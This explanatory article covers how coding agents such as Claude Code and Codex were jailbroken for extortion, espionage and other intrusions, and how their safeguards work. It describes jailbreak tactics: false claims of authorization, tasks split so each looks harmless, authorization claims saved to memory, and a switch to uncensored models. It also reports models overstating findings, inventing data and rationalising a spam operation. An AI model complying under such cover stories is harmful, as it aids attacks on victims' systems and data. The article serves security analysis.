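# Jailbroken coding agents and the misuse of older AI models

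## Coding agents, their safeguards and what a jailbreak is

A coding agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands on a computer. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Programmers use them to write, test and repair software. Breaking into a computer system takes much the same skills, since an intruder also has to read unfamiliar code, write small programs and run them. Both companies train their models to refuse malicious work, but in 2025 and 2026 criminals and state-backed hackers got the models to do it anyway, often by lying about who they were or what the work was for.

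AI companies release new models every few months and usually keep selling older ones, so if the newest model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker may have several older ones to try. How much this helps the attacker depends on where each safeguard is located and who can change it.

### From a bug to a tested fix

A coding agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. On its own, the model can only produce text. The rest of the agent is ordinary software, called the harness, which gives the model a set of tools and carries out the actions the model proposes.

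A University of Maryland course exercise uses a to-do-list program with a small bug. The program is supposed to sort tasks by a rule written in its code. But when a user adds an overdue low-priority task and a future high-priority task, it breaks the rule by listing the overdue one last. A programmer opens Claude Code in the project's folder and asks it to fix the bug.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how such a repair usually goes. The model first asks to run the project's tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The harness runs them and returns the error output. The model reads it, searches for the files that deal with sorting, reads those, and writes a change to the faulty function. Then it asks to run the tests again. If the overdue task still comes last, the cycle repeats. In each round, the model proposes an action, and the harness executes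 it and adds the result to the text the model uses to decide what to propose next.

The same loop works for tasks other than to-do lists. Claude Code can run any command that its user could type at the terminal, and one request can set off dozens of actions in a row. An agent that complies with a harmful request carries it out itself, while a chatbot only produces instructions that somebody still has to follow.

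### Model, platform and agent software

"Claude Code" refers only to the software on the user's computer. That software uses a model generation, meaning one released model in a maker's series, such as Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The service that delivers the model may be the maker's own app, a cloud platform from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or another company's code editor. Programs often reach the model through an API, a direct connection to it, and identify themselves with an API key, a secret code that gives them paid access.

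These parts change independently. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the shortcut "opus" in Claude Code selects Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's platform, though users can also pick a model by its full name. Opus 5.5 also needs a fairly recent version of Claude Code. Updating the agent may therefore change which model a shortcut selects, but it doesn't change the models themselves. If somebody misuses Claude Code, investigators can tell little about the safeguards involved until they know which model the person used and through which service.

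### Dual use

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "Find vulnerabilities in my code" as its example of a request with two possible purposes. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. A list of such flaws would help the owner repair the program, but it would also help an intruder break in. Both would send the same files with the same words, and the model cannot check whether the code belongs to the person asking.

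Work of this sort is dual use, meaning it is useful to both defenders and attackers. In a 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. Prohibited use includes writing ransomware. The high-risk group includes writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. The low-risk group includes finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign use includes repairing a known flaw. Whether a penetration test is legitimate or a crime depends on who is doing it and who authorized it, and the code doesn't contain that information.

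### The layers of protection

Makers use several safeguards because they expect each one to fail some of the time. The first is safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists recognizing attempts to generate malicious code as one of the skills Claude learns this way, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse requests to steal credentials. Safety training changes the model's weights, so its effect is present on every platform that runs the model. The effect is also slow to change. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company never updates the weights behind an existing model name and releases any improved version under a new one. A weakness in the training of Opus 4.6 therefore remains until the model is retired, which means that its provider no longer serves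 it to ordinary customers.

Safety classifiers are quicker to repair. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests and outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous. It runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can replace it without changing the model or asking users to install anything. In June 2026, after researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic took about two weeks to train a classifier that stops the technique in more than 99 percent of cases (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

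Some of those false alarms are deliberate. Because a classifier will misjudge borderline requests, the provider can set it to block a band of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A blocked request may go to a less capable fallback model, which answers instead. The fallback was Opus 4.8 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.2 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

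A company that builds its product on someone else's model has no say in the provider's safeguards. In *Request blocked by Anthropic*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a reply to a blocked user explains that Cursor passes on Anthropic's decision and cannot change it. The reply adds that the filter checks the whole conversation and codebase, so even a harmless message can trigger it. It also says that the cyber safeguards on Opus 4.7 are noticeably stricter than those on 4.6, and lists 4.6 among the models the user could switch to. An old model therefore gets a new classifier only if the provider decides to put one in front of it.

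Permission prompts and sandboxes run on the user's own machine. In its most cautious mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Many programmers find this tiresome, and in August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most paid plans. In this mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier checks the agent's actions and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only commands run through the terminal. Codex starts with its sandbox on and network access off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, but a single startup option removes both the sandbox and the approval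 prompts.

The user can change most of these settings in seconds, though an employer can lock some of them. According to a University of Vermont guide, users cannot override an administrator's rule denying access to a file, but they can widen certain sandbox limits. Local controls exist to protect the user from a careless or hijacked agent. They offer almost no protection against a user who means harm, since that person owns the machine and answers the prompts. Anthropic notes that the reviewing model in auto mode can lift a block when the user names the action and approves it, and anyone can leave the mode altogether.

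Account monitoring relies on the provider's records, mostly after the event. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions, then looks across the summaries for harmful patterns in an account, because a series of requests can be harmful even when each looks innocent alone. It can then warn the user or close the account. Noticing the pattern takes longer than closing the account. The provider also needs to see the traffic, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* notes that Amazon's Bedrock platform does not yet support human review of automated safety flags.

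With vetted access, the provider checks a user's identity and purpose, then loosens the other layers by offering a stronger or less restricted model. Anthropic's program has three tiers, the highest of which involves a review together with the US government. The company aims to answer applications within seven business days, up from two in an earlier version of its help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. It can later narrow or withdraw the access it grants. OpenAI runs a similar scheme named Daybreak. After approval, an administrator must still enable the access, and it must be on for the request in question. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that such schemes let AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. That is a real drawback, but the code in a dual-use request doesn't show whether the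 user's purpose is legitimate. Providers can at least check information about the user, and it is hard to see how else they could decide.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and retraining

A jailbreak is a way for a user to prompt a model into doing what its safeguards should prevent. In one common kind, the user falsely claims authorization by pretending to be a security tester working for the target. This can succeed because such requests are dual-use, meaning that a real tester could legitimately make the same one.

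Jailbreaks range from narrow ones, which unlock one specific behaviour, to universal ones, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviours. Some get no further than the safety margin and unlock only behaviour that was probably harmless anyway. A jailbreak's importance also depends on its capability gain, which is what it lets an attacker do that existing tools don't. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely jailbreak-proof, so it aims to make serious jailbreaks hard to find.

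People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which a third party's text hijacks someone else's agent. For example, a file in the to-do-list project might contain a planted sentence telling any AI that reads it to send the user's passwords to an outside address. The model receives the file and the programmer's request as the same kind of text, so it may act on both. Here the user is the victim, and the local controls are especially useful. Anthropic points out that a sandbox limiting network access keeps a hijacked agent from leaking sensitive information to servers the user has not approved. In auto mode, Claude Code also removes the contents of files and web pages from what it sends to the reviewing model, so planted text cannot influence the reviewer directly.

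Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run and retrain it. In February 2026, OpenAI expected that many models with strong cyber skills would soon be widely available, including open-weight ones. An attacker can retrain such a model until it no longer refuses, which makes clever prompting unnecessary. If the attacker runs it on their own hardware, the other safeguards are missing too, because the maker can't screen requests with a classifier, close the attacker's account or recall the copy.

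## Extortion and espionage with Claude Code in 2025

In two well-documented cases from 2025, attackers used Claude Code through Anthropic accounts, so the company had records of what they did and could cut off their access. Anthropic disclosed an extortion operation in August, by an actor it calls GTG-2002, and an espionage campaign in November, by a group it calls GTG-1002. Nearly everything publicly known about either case comes from Anthropic, so the details are hard to check.

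### The extortion operation

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a cybercriminal who stole data from organizations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organizations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal seems to have chosen them mostly because they were easy to get into. Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways staff use to reach an internal network from outside, and identified vulnerable ones.

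Once inside a network, Claude Code looked for the most important machines and collected passwords. It rewrote a tool so that Windows' built-in antivirus program would miss it. It went through the stolen files, which included medical records, bank details and export-controlled documents from a defense contractor. It used a victim's financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note that quoted the victim's figures. The demands mostly ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, with a deadline of two or three days. The criminal relied entirely on the threat of exposure, whereas ordinary ransomware encrypts a victim's files. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid.

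Anthropic gives no figure for Claude Code's share of the work. The criminal gave Claude Code standing instructions on which methods to prefer and which targets to prioritize, but it made many of the decisions itself, including which data to take. In its November report, Anthropic described the operation as still directed by humans.

The standing instructions also contained a cover story, in which the criminal claimed to be testing network security under official support contracts. This might explain why Claude scanned networks and tried passwords, since real testers do both. It explains the ransom notes less well, since real testers don't blackmail their clients. Anthropic gives no other reason why Claude wrote them.

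The company also does not say how it first noticed the operation, which it dated to June 2025 in its November report. According to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), Anthropic banned the accounts as soon as it discovered them, built a classifier for this type of activity and added another detection method. It also gave the authorities technical details of the attack. Within weeks of Anthropic announcing these measures, a much better-resourced group was using Claude Code to break into networks.

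### The espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and counts roughly thirty targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* puts the number at four.

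The operators had built a framework that ran many copies of Claude Code at once. It broke each attack into small technical tasks, handed them to separate copies and collected the results. The copies used ordinary open-source security tools, which the operators had connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software.

An attack began when an operator specified a target. Claude mapped the target's systems and searched them for flaws. In one example from the report, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and confirming that the code worked. The operator then spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the break-in. After approval, Claude entered the network, gathered passwords and keys, and tried them on other machines. The operator reviewed what it had gathered and decided whether Claude could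 enter more sensitive systems.

In another example, Claude worked in a database for two to six hours, copying account details, creating a hidden account for later use and sorting the material by its value to an intelligence service. The operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to steal. Claude kept written records throughout so that another operator could take over, and Anthropic has evidence that the group later passed its access to other teams.

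Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic's web summary of the campaign (2025) reports perhaps four to six critical human decisions for each target. In December 2025, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath to Congress. The transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), records his preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one human.

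Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results before relying on them, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Graham added that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques. The group mainly gained speed and the ability to attack many targets at once.

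Anthropic noticed the attacks within two weeks of the first confirmed one. According to Graham, one of its automated systems, which include classifiers and pattern-matching rules, raised an alert that led to a human investigation. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its cyber classifiers and began work on a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Banning accounts has limits, though, and by 2026 some attackers were using API keys stolen from other customers.

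Neither report names the model generation the attackers used. Graham thought they had probably chosen Claude for its coding and agentic abilities, and Anthropic's summary notes that the attack depended on abilities that had been absent or much weaker a year earlier. Both remarks suggest a fairly recent model, but outsiders can't tell whether it was the newest or an older one that was easier to jailbreak. The two cases are therefore poor evidence on the risk of keeping old models available.

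### Why splitting a task defeats refusals

The spies got past Claude's safety training by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms carrying out defensive tests, and by splitting their attacks into tasks that each looked harmless.

A safety-trained model can judge a request only from the text it receives. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to list the services running on a server. In a second session, they supply a few passwords and ask which machines accept them, and in a third, they provide access to a database and ask for a description of its tables. System administrators and hired security testers routinely make such requests. Together the requests amount to a break-in if they concern the same company and that company hasn't agreed to them. No single session contains either fact, so even a model that is very good at recognizing attacks couldn't identify this one.

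In the espionage campaign, the framework kept track of the overall attack, so the individual copies of Claude didn't need to. Graham testified that the group also spread its work across a network of many accounts and hid where the traffic came from. Even an investigator who read everything in one account might have found only part of an attack. The false role helped explain requests that still looked suspicious.

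At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request to find vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. But defenders make such requests too, so refusing them all would deprive defenders of a useful tool, while attackers would still have the scanners and password crackers that the spies were already using. When Magaziner described how the attackers had presented their work as defensive, Graham called this one of the key issues in cybersecurity.

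Splitting the attack into tasks probably doesn't explain the whole failure. Anthropic's full report describes Claude as carrying out individual tasks without access to the wider malicious purpose, but also as keeping context across sessions over several days, documenting the complete progress of an attack and sorting stolen data by intelligence value. Any session in which Claude sorted data this way contained strong evidence of spying. Either the false role led Claude to interpret that evidence as innocent, or Claude complied despite it. Anthropic hasn't published the prompts, so it is impossible to tell how much each deception contributed.

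Account monitoring has a better chance of catching an operation that is split into parts. According to the report, the attack's persistence eventually triggered detection, but the campaign was already under way by then.

### The dispute over evidence and autonomy

The November report drew criticism within days, much of it about missing evidence. When a security company describes an attack, it usually publishes indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses the attackers used or digital fingerprints of their files, so that other organizations can search their own networks for the same traces. Anthropic published none. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher who found nothing in the report that defenders could act on. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and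 that ways to detect them already existed. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a security specialist known as djnn complains that the report doesn't identify the tools, the stolen information or the organizations at risk.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements. This may have protected some likely victims, but the public still could not check Anthropic's account. For example, the web summary originally put the attack's speed at thousands of requests per second, an error that outsiders had no data to catch. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

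The 80 to 90 percent estimate is also hard to interpret. mbgsec (2025), a personal security blog, asks whether it refers to lines of code or to the importance of the work. Anthropic's report bases it on the tempo of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity, but gives no calculation. The result depends heavily on what is counted. In the report's two worked examples, reading and approving took the operators about 3 to 5 percent of the total time, compared with the 10 to 20 percent of effort that Anthropic assigns to humans overall. Neither number seems to include building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part and "human intensive."

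People also disagreed about how autonomous the attack was. Anthropic's summary describes a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention." Klein was more careful, telling CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" because Claude had to wait for a human to review its findings before moving to the next stage. The House Committee on Homeland Security, in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called it "partially autonomous," which fits the evidence better. The Wall Street Journal, as summarized in *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, reported that operators often did little more than tell Claude to continue or ask whether it was sure. Some of these messages determined whether a break-in went ahead.

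Other critics doubted that current agents could do what Anthropic described. Several researchers told reporters that in their experience, agents couldn't complete long tasks without human help and weren't much better than older tools at automating attacks. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why attackers would get what they want from a model 90 percent of the time when other users don't. This seems to misread the figure, which is Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic has not published how often Claude refused or failed. A system that makes thousands of requests can succeed despite many failures, and most of the group's intrusion attempts did fail.

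There is also evidence on this point from outside Anthropic. CyberScoop notes that earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University built a similar framework around a publicly available version of ChatGPT and automated large parts of a ransomware attack. At the December hearing, Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor and former security chief at Twitter, cited a new Stanford study in which an AI agent tested a live network alongside ten professional testers. The agent outperformed nine of them, and 82 percent of the flaws it reported were real. These results make it difficult to argue that agents of that period were incapable of the September operation, though neither confirms what happened. The Stanford agent's false reports also fit Anthropic's account of a capable system whose results needed checking.

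Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta published open-weight models, so it had a stake too. Anthropic did use the case to argue for policies it favours, including continued limits on exports of advanced chips to China. That is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't make Anthropic's account false.

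Others found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American service whose owner could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted the attention and meant to send Washington a message. Graham's explanation was simply that Claude was better than the alternatives. Anthropic's evidence for Chinese involvement includes the group's technical infrastructure, its choice of targets, and its working hours, which followed the Chinese working day, with breaks for lunch and public holidays. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking. Anthropic's records of what Claude did could be accurate even if the company is wrong about who the attackers were.

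Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, praised Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but listed several things that remained unknown, including which tasks AI had really sped up, how often humans had to step in and how reliable the results were. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) later answered part of this. It describes how Claude used a flaw in a public web server to reach one victim's internal cloud systems, collected keys there and used them to move further into the network. Claude adapted when it came across systems that nobody had prepared it for, and it gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records. A human then directed the final download to the attackers' own machine, so this account seems to leave slightly more of the work to people than the 2025 report did.

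Guru and colleagues also compared GTG-1002 with other attackers, using 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 used 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue. The median was 16, but dozens of less dangerous actors used about as many as GTG-1002. It stood out because its framework let Claude carry out one stage after another inside a live network. Only 54 of the 832 actors used Claude to move from machine to machine within a network. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the highest possible risk score, but Anthropic designed the score and awards extra points for using agentic tools, so this adds little to what the company had already concluded.

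All of this new detail still comes from Anthropic. MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attacks, now has an entry for the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, but its list of techniques relies on Anthropic's own report. The exact division of labour between Claude and its operators therefore remains unconfirmed. There is much less doubt that the method works, since Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found it among every class of attacker the company had investigated since this campaign. In those cases, humans still chose the targets and reviewed what to steal.

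## What attackers' session logs showed in 2026

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex keep session logs on the computer where they run. These logs contain the user's prompts, the tools the agent used, the model's written reasoning and any policy blocks. Anyone who gains access to the computer can read them without help from Anthropic or OpenAI. The public had only Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaigns, but in 2026 security researchers obtained logs that several attackers had left behind and could see what the models had done and what they had refused to do.

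Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), published in April, examines the server of a person who broke into Mexican government systems. In June, the malware research group OALABS Research published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, which follows one attacker through more than 1,000 sessions. The broadest collection comes from Talos, Cisco's threat research group. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported in August that Talos had gathered files hackers accidentally exposed online, including prompt histories from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos found people using AI to write malicious software, to run larger criminal operations, and to search for vulnerabilities, sometimes legally.

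### A novice and fourteen companies

The attacker in the OALABS case ran his agents on a server he had broken into. Its owner, a friend of the research group, noticed him and downloaded his entire working directory before cleaning the machine. The files documented break-ins at at least 14 companies.

Claude did almost all of the hacking. The attacker's prompts were full of typos and often as vague as "recon this," a request to gather information about a target. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), Claude then looked for exposed services, identified likely flaws, wrote code to exploit them, confirmed its access and collected data. It also wrote a report on each victim, explaining how it had got in and estimating what the stolen data was worth. The attacker mainly used Codex for background research, such as how criminals sell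 access to company networks.

The attacker's most ambitious theft failed. HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI's Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities* describes how he copied an encrypted wallet file from a system holding nearly 70 bitcoin, then had Claude design a way to spread the password guessing across fourteen machines he had already hacked. Kashif (2026), in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, values the bitcoin at $4 million. The logs do not confirm that he made money from any of his victims.

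He also asked Claude to edit his résumé, which included his name and education, and later confirmed his home internet address while checking whether somebody had hacked one of his own machines. The researchers believe he is a young man living in Addis Ababa.

The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI released in December. Their successors, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, came out in the sixth week of 2026, according to AI Frontier's *Week 6, 2026* (2026). That same week, on February 2, he broke into a software developer's server that had Claude Code installed. Two weeks later, he copied the whole installation to his own server. Both models were only a few months old when he started and had only just been replaced. By June, Opus 4.5 was three generations behind Opus 4.8, according to *Mythos Buster*, a post on the security blog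 flyingpenguin.

OALABS Research thinks the models' age may have made them more willing to help, but considers the attacker's cover story the clearer explanation. It is also uncertain whether he chose an older model on purpose, because he was working from a copy of someone else's installation that may have kept the previous owner's settings.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but, with one exception, not the more powerful Fable or Mythos models. Stricter safeguards could explain this, but so could availability, since Anthropic only revealed Mythos in April.

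### Claims of permission

The attacker described nearly all his requests as part of an authorized red-team exercise, a form of penetration testing. OALABS remarks that such exercises and ransomware attacks often differ only in who pays for the report. When a model blocked a request, the attacker used milder words and stressed the authorization more, which usually worked.

The person who attacked the Mexican government claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Ahmed (2026), in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, notes how similar the two strategies were. The activity began on December 27, 2025. The attacker wrote to Claude in Spanish and told it to act as an elite hacker. Claude initially refused, citing its safety policies, but the attacker kept changing the scenario until it cooperated.

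Claude then wrote programs that scanned government websites, attacked their login pages and tried large numbers of passwords. It also seems to have helped plan how to move between internal systems. The attacker gained full control of at least one machine and took about 150 gigabytes of data, including records of births, marriages and deaths. Some of the files appear to come from a tax administration, and others contained passwords for a regional water utility's systems.

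Unlike Anthropic in its espionage report, Oasis Security published the address of the attacker's server and pictures of the logs, which other investigators can examine. Oasis doesn't say which Claude model the attacker used. The newest Opus model at the time, Opus 4.5, was about a month old, so he could have used a current model or an older one.

Talos found the same pattern among many other users, none of whom needed elaborate technical tricks. Often they only had to say they owned the equipment they wanted to attack, or that the work was for a bug bounty or hacking contest. Some split the work into harmless-looking pieces. One Russian-speaking fraudster saved a claim of authorization in the model's long-term memory, so that it applied to every new session.

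In one of Talos's cases, the operator of a bulk-mail system wanted to send messages to tens of millions of old addresses to learn which were still in use. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up with him and called the plan "phishing-adjacent," but it dropped its ethical objection after he replied that they were former users of his own website. The model already had evidence against this claim, because the names of the data files suggested that the addresses came from other companies, but it invented an innocent explanation without being asked. Talos also found complaints from 2009 to 2011 that the website had harvested people's address books, which makes the operator's claim even less believable.

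In other sessions, models asked for proof. When an inexperienced bug hunter wanted to test a company's systems, the model asked for a link to the bounty program or a written description of what the company had authorized. It later agreed to confirm flaws by reading data, but not to change anything on a live system. But just repeating that the work was for a bug bounty sometimes got it to continue.

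A Brazilian operator had similarly mixed results. A model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorization or to build a fake form for collecting passwords. In other conversations, the operator said he owned the site or server, and the model attacked its passwords. This inconsistency helps attackers, who can keep trying new conversations until the model complies.

### When the refusals came

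OALABS counted nine policy violations by Claude and one by Codex. Most came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. According to HEAL Security, others came when he targeted individuals and families. The models often recognized that a real tester would have no reason to sell a client's data, but the attacker still got a list of options, including extortion, selling access and direct theft. Claude also wrote a report titled "Goldmine" that ranked the victims by likely value.

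The refusal probably came late because the attacker's cover story fitted every earlier step. He already had the data by the time he asked about money, so refusing then might still prevent extortion but not the break-in.

Ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions do not establish a refusal rate of one percent. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that Codex alone refused several requests, including one to scan live targets without authorization and one to display an API key. The count of ten therefore probably covers only formal blocks, not every refusal a model gave in its own words. A single session can also contain many requests. The recovered folders held some of the developer's own sessions from before the theft, and it is unclear whether the total of more than 1,000 includes them.

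One of Talos's cases involved the operator of a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. He wanted software for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic from many devices at once. He told the model he was testing his home network's protection. After some questions about the target, the model built the software.

He then complained that his bots weren't connecting properly and mentioned Android TVs, of which he seemed to control nearly 2,000. The model began to object, and its objections grew stronger as he kept insisting that the devices were his own virtual machines. The conversation already contained enough information to show that this was unlikely, but by then the model had delivered the basic tool. Each refusal still made his botnet harder to run, because he knew little about programming and needed the model to fix and improve the software.

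An early refusal did not always stop an attack either. A Spanish-speaking attacker had set up an agent to look for flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, some of which handle cryptocurrency. His model refused to help. After trying for a long time to persuade it, he switched to an uncensored model, which complied. The agent then went through a list of targets by itself. From at least one app, it copied data on more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets, and it prepared a withdrawal.

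Talos found little or no sign that the models refused requests from the operators of a toolkit named Hephaestus. Much as the spies had done in 2025, the operators divided their attacks among specialized agents, more than a dozen in all, without giving any agent the overall goal. They compromised a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia.

Talos concludes that safeguards accomplished little even when they worked. In a note signed Sergei, a member of OALABS argues against making them stricter. Claude blocked his team several times while they were using it to build a tool for analyzing the logs, and he expects that attackers could do the same work with less restrictive models such as Kimi. The Telegram case supports his argument, though the botnet case suggests that refusals do more to hold back people who don't know of alternatives.

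### What skill still changed

The OALABS attacker shows how much a beginner can do with a coding agent. Talos, by contrast, concludes that an attacker's skill largely determines the result. In its cases, novices produced malicious tools that worked but had few functions, and struggled to improve them. Experts built highly effective attack platforms or steadily found previously unknown flaws.

These findings are compatible. The OALABS attacker got into many systems by exploiting publicly known flaws, which Claude could do with little direction. He did much worse at making money and at protecting his identity. An agent can write an exploit for someone who couldn't write one himself, but it won't necessarily warn him about mistakes such as leaving his résumé on a victim's server.

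Programming and running a criminal operation are also different skills. Talos judged the bulk-mail operator to be experienced with email but fairly weak at software development. He understood how mail providers limit unwanted messages, and his experience helped him notice when the statistics looked wrong. He also contributed several design ideas, but the model did most of the programming, sometimes after instructions as short as "u do it." It made many mistakes, and fixing them took up a substantial share of the sessions. The feature that verifies a message's sender to mail providers was broken for the whole recorded period, so Gmail began limiting the operator's messages.

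Another operator, probably a French speaker, used AI to turn public research on a flaw in web software into an automated system for stealing passwords and access keys. He could run large scans, but his code contained mislabeled vulnerabilities and features that didn't work as advertised. The collected files appear to contain information from 54 of the 9,180 addresses on one target list. That low success rate may be good enough for an attack that runs automatically against so many targets.

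The agents were persistent but still failed at some tasks. The Brazilian operator's agent tried about 1.9 million passwords against a website without finding one that worked. A Chinese-speaking operator's agent performed more than 4,200 actions in two sessions. It found a way to watch recordings from live surveillance cameras without an account, but its repeated attempts to take over a server using newly published exploit code failed.

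### What the logs leave out

Researchers have these records because attackers were careless. The OALABS attacker copied whole installations, including their histories, onto machines he didn't fully control. The person who attacked the Mexican government stored the stolen databases unencrypted on a server that investigators later examined. Rapid7 recovered similar material from a cryptocurrency fraud server, including evidence that the operator had tried to get past a model's safety controls. CloudSEK used recovered files, including instructions to an agent, to reconstruct another crypto thief's July activity almost day by day.

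More careful attackers can avoid this. *Lab Notes* (2026), a blog post on Claude Code's logs as evidence, explains that the files have no protection against tampering, so anyone who controls the computer can delete or change them. The public cases therefore probably overrepresent clumsy attackers. Attackers who delete or change their logs may be more skilled and get more out of the same models.

flyingpenguin goes further and argues that attackers who run models on their own hardware leave no logs at all. That is too strong. OALABS got its logs from the machine where the agents ran, not from Anthropic or OpenAI, and Talos recovered records of the Telegram attacker's work with an uncensored model. An attacker with a local model can be just as careless.

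Successful attacks are also easier to notice than abandoned ones, so refusals that worked are likely to be missing from the record. A server's owner may discover an intruder who is using it to attack other companies, but nobody investigates a person who asked for help with a break-in, was refused and gave up. Talos's collection is somewhat less affected because it includes failed projects and many objections by models. But readers can't tell from it whether newer models refused more often, because Talos doesn't report how many sessions it examined or how many contained a refusal, and its case studies mostly refer to "the model" or "AI" without naming a version.

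Even a complete log may not show whether the user was a criminal. Talos found one person taking part in a real, private bug bounty program, with written limits on which systems to test. The model helped document more than 40 findings, and Talos says the work appears legitimate. In other cases, Talos couldn't tell whether the user had a client or had invented one to persuade the model. The models were right to help any of these users who were telling the truth.

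Finding an agent on a criminal's server doesn't prove that it was used in the crime. A Turkish-speaking operator broke into file-sharing programs, mostly by trying default or weak passwords, and used the computers they ran on to mine cryptocurrency. At one point, 582 machines were connected to his system. He used AI for programming and administration throughout his servers, but Talos found no conversation linking AI to his mining tools, so he may have built them without it.

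## Tests of whether coding agents refuse to write malware

To estimate how often coding agents refuse malicious work, researchers give several agents the same set of malicious requests and count the refusals. Session logs can't be used for this because they come from a few careless attackers. *Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced JAWS-Bench, one of the most thorough of these tests. Most earlier tests only recorded whether a model refused or produced something harmful, but JAWS-Bench also checks whether the malware runs.

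### How JAWS-Bench scores an agent

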